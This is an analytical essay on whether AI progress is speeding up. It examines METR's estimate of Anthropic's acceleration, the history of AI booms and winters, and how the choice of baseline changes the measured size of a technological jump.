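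The estimated speed-up also depends on the method of analysis. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary on a little-known website, gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 across different methods. The low end would mean almost no speed-up.

Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected the substantial acceleration it found, and that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. According to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of the report, METR reasoned that improvements in AI tend to become harder to find and depend on growing compute, so a marked speed-up would probably require a remarkable increase in something else. The finding deserves somewhat more trust because it contradicted the team's expectations, which gave them less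 reason to look for it.

However, outsiders cannot check most of the evidence. The agreement allowed Anthropic to remove any non-public information, and the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. It also refused a few requests for data. According to Bot Mutiny, METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models, and it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer.

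Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. Both reasons are plausible, but the public still has to take METR's word that the hidden evidence supports its number.

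Anthropic's own earlier estimates were not far off. In a public report in August, the company estimated that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

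The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either number, but it mattered because Anthropic had set an early warning threshold for the automation of research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed low catastrophic risks, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

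### Released and unreleased models

The size of the speed-up depends on which models one counts. Anthropic had reported a factor of 1.7 in the technical document for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic has not released. METR calls the main ones Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic finished training the first in July, the second in August or September and the third in September or October.

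Progress in public models alone can be read as a single step up at Mythos, with the rate otherwise unchanged. Mowshowitz calls this a valid claim, though he always doubted it, and he thinks the unreleased models refute it. The evidence did look like a single step when Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 4.7. The company had fitted a straight line to the AECI scores of its leading models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of about 13.6 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above that line, equivalent to about five months of progress at that rate. Opus 4.7, a later but weaker model, was only one point above it, within the margin of error.

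Leaving out unreleased models can hide a real speed-up if a company holds back its strongest models for longer than it used to. Including them can exaggerate a speed-up unless all the models are dated in the same way. Suppose a company releases its models three months after training them. If someone dates the older models by their release and the newest by the end of training, twelve months of progress will appear to take nine, and the slope will look a third steeper even though the pace hasn't changed.

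The choice of companies matters at least as much. When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up shrank to 1.4, according to Bot Mutiny. METR suggested that the gap may exist because earlier figures for Anthropic were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Mythos had already led to a similar disagreement. Todd's blog describes it as about six months of progress in 2.2 months on Anthropic's index, although outside analysts had placed it on trend on the ECI. A reader replied that both charts use the same data from Anthropic, and that the ECI chart only converts the scores so that Mythos can be compared with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos was therefore far ahead of Anthropic's past progress but roughly on the industry's trend.

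This suggests that some of Anthropic's acceleration may have been one company catching up or pulling ahead, which would not necessarily speed up the whole field. METR warns that the company's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. The ECI, which covers public models from all the large developers, has shown no clear second break since 2024. The evidence for a speed-up in 2024 is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence for another since October 2025. The unreleased models may be the first sign of a wider speed-up. If so, the ECI should start to rise noticeably faster than 15 points a year as companies release them.

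### Spending, new methods and AI in research

The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano attribute much of the recent acceleration to spending. But METR is confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute.

These claims conflict less than they seem to. If training compute quadruples every year, both before and after the break, that growth may drive a great deal of progress each year, but it can't by itself explain why progress sped up. METR's finding is therefore strong evidence against the simplest spending explanation, that Anthropic sped up because it began enlarging its training runs more quickly. Spending could still explain the speedup in other ways, since a company can also spend more on experiments, researchers, training data, and running the AI agents that help its staff.

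New methods are a good candidate explanation for faster progress in 2024 and 2025. *METR Time Horizons* cites an estimate by Whitfill and colleagues that compute historically grew threefold to fourfold a year, about as fast as time horizons did. Time horizons then began to grow about tenfold a year, though the cost of compute grew no faster than before. The essay credits reinforcement learning, which improved models greatly using only a small part of their training compute. While that part was small, companies could multiply it quickly without greatly increasing the total.

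Such growth has to end when reinforcement learning takes up a large share of the budget, because spending on it can then grow only as fast as the budget. The essay therefore predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, while allowing that progress might speed up instead. By September 2026 the ECI showed no slowdown, and METR found a speedup at Anthropic. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow or something else had begun to speed up progress.

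METR attributes perhaps 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration to the use of AI in research, but stresses that this number is very uncertain. Taken literally, it means that AI accounts for 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and that without AI the company would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old rate. METR also believes that other causes played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. As Infobae reports, the researchers mostly use the models as assistants, and METR treats the researchers' own estimates of how much time this saves as very weak evidence.

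Whether progress keeps accelerating depends partly on what caused the speed-up. If better models speed up research, that research will produce still better models sooner, and progress could keep accelerating even with a steady budget. But each improvement may also be harder to find than the last, and AI agents need chips that experiments and customers need too. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in compute, data or new ideas over the next twelve months. But its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information, and it isn't confident in the conclusion. Anthropic removed the detailed analysis from the public version. McCandlish has promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis of its pace. The report will be most useful if it separates what AI contributes to research from what the company spends on running the AI.

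## The case from earlier booms and AI winters

In the 1960s and again in the 1980s, many people believed that machine intelligence had just leapt forward and that much more progress would follow within a few years. Both times they were wrong about what came next. People who attribute today's impression of a leap to optimism can argue that it is the same feeling again and that, even when sincere, it is weak evidence about the next few years.

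The failed promises are easy to document, but it is harder to show that insiders always shared the excitement, because many experienced researchers were uneasy by the 1980s. There is also a dispute about whether the first of the two booms ended in a winter.

### Promises and demonstrations

In 1960 Herbert Simon, who had presented the Logic Theorist at Dartmouth, declared that in much less than 25 years machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations". The computing historian Thomas Haigh quotes him in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM. Simon also believed that computers would match the brain's ability to solve problems and handle information within a decade. He expected the workforce to have fewer scientists and executives and more wheelbarrow pushers and elephant drivers.

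Newspapers were just as hopeful. When IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a machine that translated Russian in 1954, headlines announced a "robot brain" that could translate into the King's English. The demonstration used 49 selected sentences and a vocabulary of 250 words. In 1958 the US Navy presented the perceptron, an early artificial neural network by Frank Rosenblatt. In the demonstration, a computer learned to tell left from right after about fifty attempts. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected such a machine to walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence. Rosenblatt also predicted that perceptrons might eventually learn, make decisions and translate languages, which modern neural networks now do.

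Later demonstrations were more impressive. For his 1971 thesis at MIT, Terry Winograd wrote SHRDLU, a program that followed typed English commands to move simulated blocks around a table. It could work out whether any block was bigger than every pyramid but narrower than whatever supported it, and answer questions about its own actions. Researchers hoped that the same techniques would lead to a general understanding of language, but they did not, according to Haigh's later column in Communications of the ACM, *How the AI Boom Went Bust*. Winograd eventually admitted that he had carefully scripted the program's famous dialogue and that the program was never reliable, even with blocks.

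Collections of old predictions need care because critics exaggerate too. In a March 1988 trade-magazine column, *AI: great expectations*, the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks mocked a Stanford professor for a prediction made in 1962. By his account, the professor had expected programming to be obsolete by 1963 because people would talk to neural networks in English. When Brooks republished the column in 2025, he looked up the paper, by Bernard Widrow. It describes a machine with six artificial neurons and 102 adjustable weights, a plan to expand to 1,500 weights, and the hope that people would one day teach such computers in human language instead of programming them. Brooks admitted exaggerating a claim that he still considered overstated. He also conceded that Widrow was right about the direction, since people now ask language models for programs, but getting there took decades of research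 and, he estimated, over a billion times as many weights.

### The ALPAC and Lighthill reports

Machine translation was the first area of AI to lose its funding. Researchers had underestimated how often a translator has to know what a sentence is about to choose between two meanings of a word. The US Department of Defense, the National Science Foundation and the CIA sponsored a review by a scientific panel, the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC). In 1966 the panel concluded that machines translated more slowly, less accurately and at greater expense than people. American funding, which had totaled about $20 million, then dried up.

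In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked the eminent applied mathematician James Lighthill to review AI, and it published his report the following year. According to Haigh, the council wanted a reason to stop funding Donald Michie's laboratory in Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. The Edinburgh department was also full of internal disputes. The report was therefore not neutral, but its criticisms could still be right.

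Lighthill supported practical automation, such as programs that recognise printed characters, and computer models of the brain. He opposed the ambitious work that aimed to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence, and he thought it had failed. He found that no part of AI had produced the major impact researchers had promised.

His main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that plans by searching has to choose among all possible sequences of actions, and with b options at each step there are b^d sequences of d steps. If b is 10, a plan of five steps has 100,000 candidates, and a computer that checks a million per second can check them all in a tenth of a second. A plan of twenty steps has 10^20 candidates, and the same computer would need about three million years. So a program can work very well on a toy problem and be useless on a slightly larger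 one, and someone watching it solve the toy problem gets no warning.

John McCarthy, who debated Lighthill in London in May 1973, later replied that AI researchers had recognised this problem from the beginning. Lighthill also wrongly predicted that researchers would abandon work on general machine intelligence within 25 years. He counted chess among the disappointments because programs played no better than amateurs, but Deep Blue beat Kasparov 24 years later.

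### Whether there was a first winter

After the report, the British government ended its support for AI at most universities. Standard histories say this began the first AI winter, from 1974 to 1980, which then spread to the United States. DARPA had reportedly spent more on AI than the rest of the world combined, and most of the money had gone to MIT and Stanford. Congress then barred the agency from funding research without a direct military purpose.

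Hans Moravec also blamed his colleagues for promising DARPA too much. He said they delivered considerably less, but felt they couldn't promise less in the next proposal than in the last one, so they promised more. He recalled officials talking about teaching some of them a lesson by cutting contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

Haigh argues that no such winter happened. His main evidence is the membership of SIGART, the AI interest group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society of computer scientists. SIGART had 1,241 members in 1973, about twice as many as in 1969, and 3,500 by the middle of 1978. Its membership grew about 19% a year before the Lighthill report and about 23% a year afterwards, when the winter should have been at its worst. The ACM's total membership grew by less than 50% between 1969 and 1978.

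Other figures are consistent with this. Nearly 1,000 people registered for the field's international conference in 1977, compared with the ten pioneers of 1956. The phrase "artificial intelligence" became steadily more common in books throughout the 1970s. Its use had stopped growing for a few years in the mid-1960s, a period that histories usually call a golden age.

These numbers are evidence that the community grew quickly, but they don't measure research progress or funding at the leading laboratories. People can join an interest group without being paid to do research, so membership can triple while the richest institutions lose their grants. Haigh accepts that any DARPA cuts would have hurt the elite laboratories most. He thinks this may explain the standard story, because their researchers and graduates gave the keynote speeches and wrote the memoirs, so their hard times were remembered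 as the whole field's. To settle how funding changed, historians would need a record of AI grants from many agencies and countries over the decade.

Simon's promise failed whether or not there was an AI winter. If Haigh is right, though, the 1970s show that a field can keep growing even when its researchers' predictions are off by decades.

### The boom in expert systems

The next winter, which Haigh calls the real one, followed a boom in expert systems. To build one, a "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists and turned their answers into rules of the form "if this, then that". A program called an inference engine then chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. If the system got a test case wrong, the engineer followed the chain back to the faulty rule and asked the specialist how to correct it. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who led this approach, claimed that a few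 hundred well-chosen rules were enough to match a professional's decisions.

The favourite example was XCON, which the computer maker DEC used to turn customers' orders into configurations it could build. Its first version had 480 rules. DEC boasted that XCON and a related system saved more than $40 million a year. Other accounts give that sum as the total over six years, but either figure was enough to impress other companies.

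By 1985, corporations were spending over a billion dollars on AI, most of it on in-house departments. Peter Hart, who started an expert-systems company, remembered about one new firm starting up each week, and Feigenbaum co-founded three.

Governments joined in, partly out of fear of Japan. In 1981 the Japanese trade ministry set aside $850 million for the Fifth Generation project, which aimed to build computers that could converse, translate, interpret pictures and reason. Feigenbaum warned Americans that without massive public investment they would lose the computer industry to Japan, as they had lost televisions and motorcycles. The US military responded with DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion between 1983 and 1993 and was funding 92 projects at 60 institutions by 1985. Britain, which had cut AI funding after the Lighthill report, started the £350 million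 Alvey programme.

Expert systems had weaknesses that demonstrations did not reveal. They were brittle, meaning they could make absurd mistakes when a case fell outside their rules. They also could not learn, so people had to write every improvement by hand. Companies had bought the software to save on experts, but they had to hire AI specialists to maintain it while a shortage of those specialists was driving up wages. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff looking after its expert systems, and few other companies could afford that.

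Doug Lenat tried to fix the brittleness with Cyc, a project to write down everyday knowledge as well as specialist rules. He estimated that writing down an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge would take about 2,000 person-years, after which the system could learn the rest by reading. The collection has since grown to 30 million rules, but Lenat's vision has not come true.

### The winter after 1987

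Some researchers saw the danger early. At the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, Drew McDermott of Yale chaired a panel on what he described as a "deep unease" among colleagues who had been in the field for more than about four years. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) records the discussion. McDermott sketched a worst case for the next five years, a scenario some people were already calling the "AI winter". Much of it came true, though some of it took longer than five years.

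| McDermott's worst case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Strategic Computing collapses because autonomous vehicles fail | DARPA gave up its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987 and cut AI funding |
| The Fifth Generation project goes nowhere | It ended in 1992 without meeting its original goals |
| Every start-up fails | Most companies that sold products based on the AI language Lisp had failed by the early 1990s |
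| Large companies lose interest | Texas Instruments and Xerox, among others, left the field |
| Researchers rename their projects | By the mid-2000s, many called their work machine learning, analytics or informatics |

McDermott himself considered this scenario unlikely, even in a milder form. His Yale colleague Roger Schank was gloomier and explained how a collapse could happen. He said large companies were filling their AI groups with people who had done little more than read a book on the subject. These groups would disappoint, and the companies' presidents would complain to officials at the top of the Defense Department. Schank also admitted his own failure to deliver. Ten years earlier, when a colleague accused him of promising too much, he had answered that he could do it all in ten years.

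Ron Ohlander, who spoke for DARPA, saw a healthy interest within government and few unrealistic expectations. He thought funding would probably continue, but three years later DARPA was making deep cuts.

In the 1980s, buyers, investors and newcomers felt a leap while many veterans had doubts, so the decade does not quite fit the claim that people inside a boom always feel one. Similarly, when neural networks were coming back into fashion in 1988, Brooks wrote in his column that old-timers who remembered the excitement of the early 1960s seemed less enthusiastic than the new converts.

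The winter had other causes besides the failure of expert systems. In 1987 the market for specialised Lisp computers, worth about half a billion dollars, collapsed mainly because ordinary workstations had become a better buy. Budget cuts under President Reagan also contributed to DARPA's retreat. The winter was not worldwide, as AI funding and publications in South Korea rose steadily in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

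Technical progress also continued, with chess ratings and training compute rising steadily throughout. Strategic Computing missed its main goals, but it produced DART, a logistics program that the US military used in the Gulf War. By one estimate, DART had saved enough by 1995 to repay everything DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. Funding and the field's reputation did fall. Haigh's count of words in books shows mentions of AI in 2010 at less than a third of their peak, and still falling.

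The gloom of those years was as misleading as the earlier excitement. At a symposium in May 2011, several founders of the field criticised its lack of progress over the previous few decades, according to MIT Technology Review's *Unthinking Machines* (2011). Marvin Minsky wondered why no robot could yet go in and repair Japan's damaged nuclear reactors. The following year, a deep learning system won the ImageNet contest.

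### Brooks's predictions

Brooks, who has worked on AI since 1976, is one of the most persistent advocates of this argument. In his 2017 MIT Technology Review essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, he wrote that people had overestimated AI in the 1960s and the 1980s and were doing so again, but that they were probably underestimating its long-term prospects.

Part of his explanation is that people judge machines as they judge one another. A person who can tell that a photograph shows people playing Frisbee will also know roughly how far a Frisbee flies and that it isn't food. The image-labelling programs of 2017 lacked this knowledge, but people who heard about them assumed they were more broadly capable. The same mistake would explain why SHRDLU seemed to understand English, although it could only handle conversation about blocks.

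Brooks also warned against "exponentialism", the belief that a quantity that has been doubling will keep doubling. As a laboratory director, he had shown sponsors how the storage of a $400 iPod grew from 10 gigabytes in 2002 to 160 in 2007. At that pace, it would have reached about 160,000 gigabytes by 2017, but the best iPhone that year had 256. Once a device could hold all their music and videos, people had little reason to pay for more storage.

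Brooks described the success of deep learning as "an isolated event", thirty years in the making. He thought others might follow, but that no law determined how often. This part of the essay has aged badly. Google researchers published the transformer the same year, and the chatbots that descend from it easily answer questions about Frisbees. Reasoning models followed, along with the measured speed-up of 2024. Brooks could still call each of these an isolated event, but events that happen every few years and build on each other are hard to distinguish from a trend.

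On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about driverless cars, AI and robotics, and space travel, and he has reviewed them every January since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) calls the present moment "peak popular hype" and the craziest cycle he has seen in fifty years. He finds that his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He had predicted that the next big thing in AI would emerge between 2023 and 2027 and would come from research that someone had already published. Large language models fit that description, though Brooks admits he had no idea it would be them.

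In the summer of 2026, Brooks stopped using his long tables of predictions. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) lists 19 predictions as still open, five of them for things he does not expect before 2050.

This is a better record than most forecasters have, but it is weaker evidence against a leap than it seems. Many of the predictions say that something will happen no earlier than a certain year, so Brooks is right whenever nothing happens, which is usually the likely outcome in robotics. He also scores the predictions himself. For example, he predicted that no driverless taxi service in a large American city would offer free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. Waymo, Google's sister company, appears to offer exactly that, but Brooks does not count it because people can still intervene remotely when a car gets stuck, a defensible reading that many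 passengers would dispute.

The subjects of Brooks's predictions matter even more than how they were scored. Of his 14 predictions about AI and robotics, six concern robots, such as one that could carry a parcel into a house or help an elderly person out of bed. Another six concern what researchers, investors and the press would come to think of AI. Only one, about a conversational program with a long memory, comes close to what language models do. None concerns programming or mathematics, and Brooks sees real progress in coding assistants. His record is good evidence that robots and driverless cars spread more slowly than their makers promise, but much weaker evidence about language models.

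### How much two or three booms can prove

Suppose that people feel a leap in nearly every boom, whether or not the trend has broken. The feeling is then weak evidence, and Bayes' rule shows how weak:

odds of a trend break, given the feeling = prior odds × P(feeling | break) / P(feeling | no break).

If people feel a leap in 90% of periods with a trend break and in 80% of periods without one, the feeling raises the odds of a break by only an eighth. An estimate of 20% would rise to about 22%. These numbers are invented, but the feeling never lowers the estimate if it is at least as common in periods with a break as in periods without one. The earlier booms are therefore a good reason to disregard excitement, but they are not evidence against a speed-up that appears in measurements. In 1960 and 1984 people had little evidence apart from demonstrations and sales, whereas today there are imperfect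 measures such as training compute, time horizons and capabilities indices.

A bolder conclusion is that the present boom will end in a winter, as earlier ones did. The small number of earlier cases is a serious problem for this conclusion. If s of n earlier cases turned out a certain way and nothing else is known, Laplace's rule of succession puts the probability that the next case will turn out the same way at (s + 1)/(n + 2). The result depends heavily on how one counts the earlier cases.

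| Way of counting | Booms | Winters | Chance that the next boom ends in a winter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard history | 2 | 2 | 75% |
| Haigh's history | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Standard history, with the deep-learning boom from 2012 as a separate case | 3 | 2 | 60% |
| Haigh's history, with the same addition | 3 | 1 | 40% |

These percentages leave out much of what is known about the present boom, so they are not forecasts. But they show that historians' disagreements about one decade can change the answer as much as anything that has happened since.

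Counting only AI booms also leaves out similar hopes that came true. Haigh points out that people made overoptimistic forecasts for computer graphics, databases and communication by computer in the same period, and that the technology eventually surpassed them. Relational databases, which store information in linked tables, are a close comparison to expert systems. Both began as bold ideas whose practicality was disputed and led to impressive prototypes, and start-ups with university connections then sold both to companies. The expert systems industry collapsed while the relational database industry produced Oracle, even though enthusiasm for the two looked much the same in 1984.

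It is more useful to ask whether the causes of the earlier failures are still present. Expert systems failed largely because people had to write and maintain every rule. Language models learn from data, so this obstacle is much smaller. But they still make confident mistakes, and somebody has to pay for checking their output. Brooks expects their usefulness to depend on added mechanisms that keep them within bounds, and nobody has invented most of these mechanisms yet.

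Today's systems also have far more users. ChatGPT alone has many millions, while XCON served a single manufacturer. Revenue is less new, because companies also spent heavily on AI in 1985, but many soon found they could not maintain the tools they bought. Customers who keep paying year after year are better evidence of value than those trying something out.

Haigh gives three main reasons why early AI depended so much on the whims of a few officials: a handful of laboratories did most of the work, they needed large and expensive computers, and they had no products that might attract other sponsors. AI now has products, but a few companies still do most of the leading research, and Brooks puts the cost of training a new large model in the billions of dollars. If a small number of investors lost confidence, much of the money could disappear again, even while millions of people kept using the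 systems it had paid for.

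## How the choice of baseline changes the size of a jump

The competing explanations rest partly on different baselines. Depending on the baseline, the same advance can equal a few months of progress or more than a century.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts developed a method for measuring the size of jumps in any technology. The group's *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) applies this method to ships, bridges, explosives and many other things to judge how likely sudden progress is in AI.

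The researchers began with an invention that might have caused a jump, such as the cotton gin, and chose a metric it might have changed, such as the pounds of cotton one person can gin in a day. They collected earlier records and decided what kind of trend these followed, usually a straight line or an exponential. Then they worked out how long that trend would have needed to get from the last record to the new one:

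- on a linear baseline, years of progress = (new value − old value) / yearly gain
- on an exponential baseline, years of progress = doubling time × log₂(new value / old value)

The discontinuity is the number of years the gain would have taken at the earlier rate, minus the number it took. In AI Impacts' example, a metric had been rising by 2 a year and stood at 600 five years ago, and a new development has now taken it to 800. At the earlier rate, that gain of 200 would have taken 100 years. It took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

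In the last step, the researchers judged whether the earlier records were so erratic that the new value could have belonged to the same trend. If so, they did not call the discontinuity robust. Across 38 trends, they found ten events that caused robust discontinuities of more than 100 years and five that caused robust discontinuities of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 events broke with the calculated trends, but those trends were too unclear for the breaks to mean much.

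About a third of the trends contained at least one robust jump of over a century. That share is roughly an upper limit for technology in general, because AI Impacts picked trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Even in these trends, such jumps accounted for only about 14% of the progress in an average trend. Neither of the AI cases, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years. The image-recognition case was AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, but its baseline was only two years of earlier contest results.

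Nuclear weapons are the clearest jump on the list. They count as a jump on any sensible baseline, although its size varies enormously with the baseline chosen. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to roughly twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT. On an exponential baseline, power had doubled every 500 years, so the step from 2 to 4,500, about 11 doublings, equals about 5,600 years of progress. AI Impacts gives a figure of about 7,000 years. A linear baseline through the same rough numbers gives three million years.

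A different metric might change the size of a jump. Per dollar, nuclear weapons were not clearly an improvement on ordinary explosives, though the evidence for that is weak. Similarly, the first transatlantic telegraph cable, in 1858, represented over 2,000 years of progress for short messages, but it took 16 hours to transmit 98 words, so a ship was still faster for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

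The shape of the trend can matter just as much. If ship sizes were growing exponentially, the steamship *Great Eastern* (1858) was about 400 years ahead of its time. But the Royal Navy's largest warships, which AI Impacts used as the baseline, grew at an ever faster rate, like a hyperbola. Against that curve, the *Great Eastern* was only 11 or 13 years early, and the warships' own jumps of more than ten years, of which there were as many as eleven on one measure, all disappear. The hyperbola was still useless for predicting later ships, because it implied infinitely large ones by the late 1860s, and it took about forty years for anyone to build a ship larger than the *Great Eastern*.

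After a trend break, an old baseline makes ordinary progress look like a series of jumps. The record temperature for superconductivity, in which a material carries electricity without resistance, had been rising by 0.41 degrees a year. In 1987 a new ceramic material raised the record by as much as 140 years of progress at that rate, and progress around that time sped up to 5.7 degrees a year. Measured against the old rate, each ordinary year that followed would have counted as 14 years of progress. Judging the AI of 2026 by the average pace since 1956 has the same effect.

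### One advance on several baselines

METR's time horizons show how large the effect can be. When METR (2026) introduced its revised measurement in January, it gave these values for the 50% horizon, among others:

| Model | Release | Horizon in minutes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 | 1.6 to 6.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 | 32 to 106 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 | 117 to 480 |
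| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 | 170 to 729 |

Suppose we use the first two models as the baseline. They are 1.95 years apart, and the horizon grew by 56.5 minutes in that time, or about 29 minutes a year. At that linear rate, the 106 minutes added between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 would take 3.7 years. On an exponential baseline, the horizon doubled 4.1 times in those 1.95 years, or once every 0.48 years. The increase from 214 to 320 minutes is 0.58 of a doubling, which would take 0.28 years at that rate. It took 0.30 years, almost exactly matching the exponential trend.

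The next table adds the previous step, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5, and two baselines that begin with the Dartmouth workshop and end with Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

| Baseline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to GPT-5 | GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential, from GPT-4 | 0.87 years | 0.28 years |
| Straight line, from GPT-4 | 5.3 years | 3.7 years |
| Exponential, from one second in 1956 | 11 years | 3.4 years |
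| Straight line, from zero in 1956 | about 180 years | about 120 years |
| Time that actually passed | 0.45 years | 0.30 years |

By the last of these baselines, each step would be a jump of over a century, in the same class as the *Great Eastern*. But nobody measured time horizons in 1956. The straight line from zero spreads the growth of a few recent years over nearly seven decades, which gives a yearly rate that probably never existed. An exponential cannot start at zero, so the table uses an invented starting value of one second. If that value were a thousandth of a second, the last step would be a jump of 1.8 years instead of 3.4.

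The exponential from GPT-4 is the easiest baseline to defend. Two points can't show whether growth is linear or exponential, but METR found that an exponential fits its longer series, which goes back to 2019, much better than a straight line. Even with this baseline, the size of the jump depends on which step is measured. GPT-5 came about five months ahead of the exponential trend, and Opus 4.5 kept that lead, so someone could show a jump by picking the step to GPT-5 or steady progress by picking the step to Opus 4.5.

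These figures are only illustrative, because the measurements are too uncertain to support such precision. The intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 overlap widely. If GPT-5 was at the bottom of its interval and Opus 4.5 at the top, the step equaled 1.3 years of progress on the exponential baseline. In the opposite case, it was a step backwards of 0.7 years. Both extremes are unlikely, especially because the two models did the same tasks, so their errors probably go partly in the same direction.

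The choice of tasks also matters. In the revision, METR added 73 tasks and removed 15, which brought its collection from 170 to 228. This lowered the horizon of the original GPT-4 by 35% and raised that of GPT-5 by 55%. With the old values for all four models, the step from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 equals 0.62 years of progress on the exponential baseline, twice the time it took. With the revised values, the same step is at the normal pace. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and therefore a slightly different trend.

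In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in how it fitted the success curves. The correction lowered recent horizons by up to 20%. If it had lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by 20% and left GPT-5's unchanged, the step would have shrunk from 0.28 years to 0.12.

Growth rates are less sensitive to measurement error than single values. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, examined another source of error, the human working times used to calculate every horizon. METR treats these times as exact, but some come from only a few people and others are estimates. In the January collection, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. When ErnestScribbler allowed for this uncertainty, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were much less certain. A systematic error as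 large as the typical difference between two people would make them too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

An error that multiplies all horizons by the same factor moves the line on a logarithmic chart up or down without changing its slope, but an error that grows with the length of the task changes the slope. For example, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, those tasks would look too short, and so would the horizons of the newest models. ErnestScribbler could not test for this and has asked METR for the data.

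### When the baseline is too short

A recent baseline avoids the absurd results of one that starts in 1956, but a short period may happen to be a slow one, which makes later progress look faster by comparison. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to the translation on uncutnews.ch, METR says this estimate could be too high, partly because there are signs that Anthropic's early growth, from 2023 to 2025, was unusually slow. METR also says the estimate could be too low, partly because there are signs that some growth rates have recently risen further.

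A ratio of two rates depends as much on the old rate as on the new one. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a series of comments on LessWrong, puts the recent trend on METR's chart at 29 points a year. If that is 1.9 times the old rate, the old rate was about 15. But if that was a slow period and Anthropic's normal pace was 20, the recent speed-up would be 1.45 times, with the same progress over the past year. METR's own estimate similarly fell to 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models.

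A single jump can distort the new rate too. Suppose progress runs at a steady 15 points a year, apart from a single six-point jump halfway through the final year. Progress in that year totals 21 points, which looks 1.4 times as fast, even though the pace was the same before and after the jump. Claude Mythos Preview, which scored 5.8 points above Anthropic's earlier trend, may have been such a jump. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd warned that it was a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that could not continue.

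METR's later data are evidence against a jump alone, but not against a jump combined with a smaller change in pace. The forum user dprkay redrew the chart several times, once without any trend lines, because the original lines seemed to favour one interpretation. A jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also fitted the points quite well, though this is one person's reading of a chart with few models on it. Slopes of 1.63 and 1.9 times the old one still lead to different forecasts, because a jump adds to progress once unless the company finds another, whereas a steeper slope adds to it every month.

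### Testing for a trend break

The usual way to test for a trend break is to compare one line with two. If y is the score (or the logarithm of the time horizon) and t is the date, the simplest candidate is

y = a + b × t,

with one slope, b, for the whole period. The alternative lets the slope change by c at a date τ and allows a jump of size d at the same moment:

y = a + b × t, before τ

y = a + b × t + c × (t − τ) + d, from τ onwards.

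Since the second version always fits at least as well as the first, the question is whether it fits better by more than its extra flexibility would achieve on random noise. One common yardstick, the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), charges a price for every adjustable number:

BIC = n × ln(RSS / n) + k × ln n,

where n is the number of data points, k the number of adjustable values, and RSS the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. The candidate with the lower BIC wins. With 15 models, a more flexible line has to reduce the squared error by at least this much:

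| What the second version may adjust | Extra values | Required reduction |
|---|---|---|
| The slope, at a date fixed in advance | 1 | 17% |
| The slope and a jump, at a date fixed in advance | 2 | 30% |
| The slope, a jump and the date itself | 3 | 42% |

Choosing the break date after looking at the data raises the chance of finding a false break. Suppose a test reports a break 5% of the time when there is none. If an analyst tries ten dates and keeps the best one, the chance of at least one false break would be about 40% if the tests were independent. Tests of neighbouring dates share most of their data, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5%. The BIC's penalty for one extra parameter doesn't fully account for this risk, and analysts who pick a break date by eye often apply no penalty for it.

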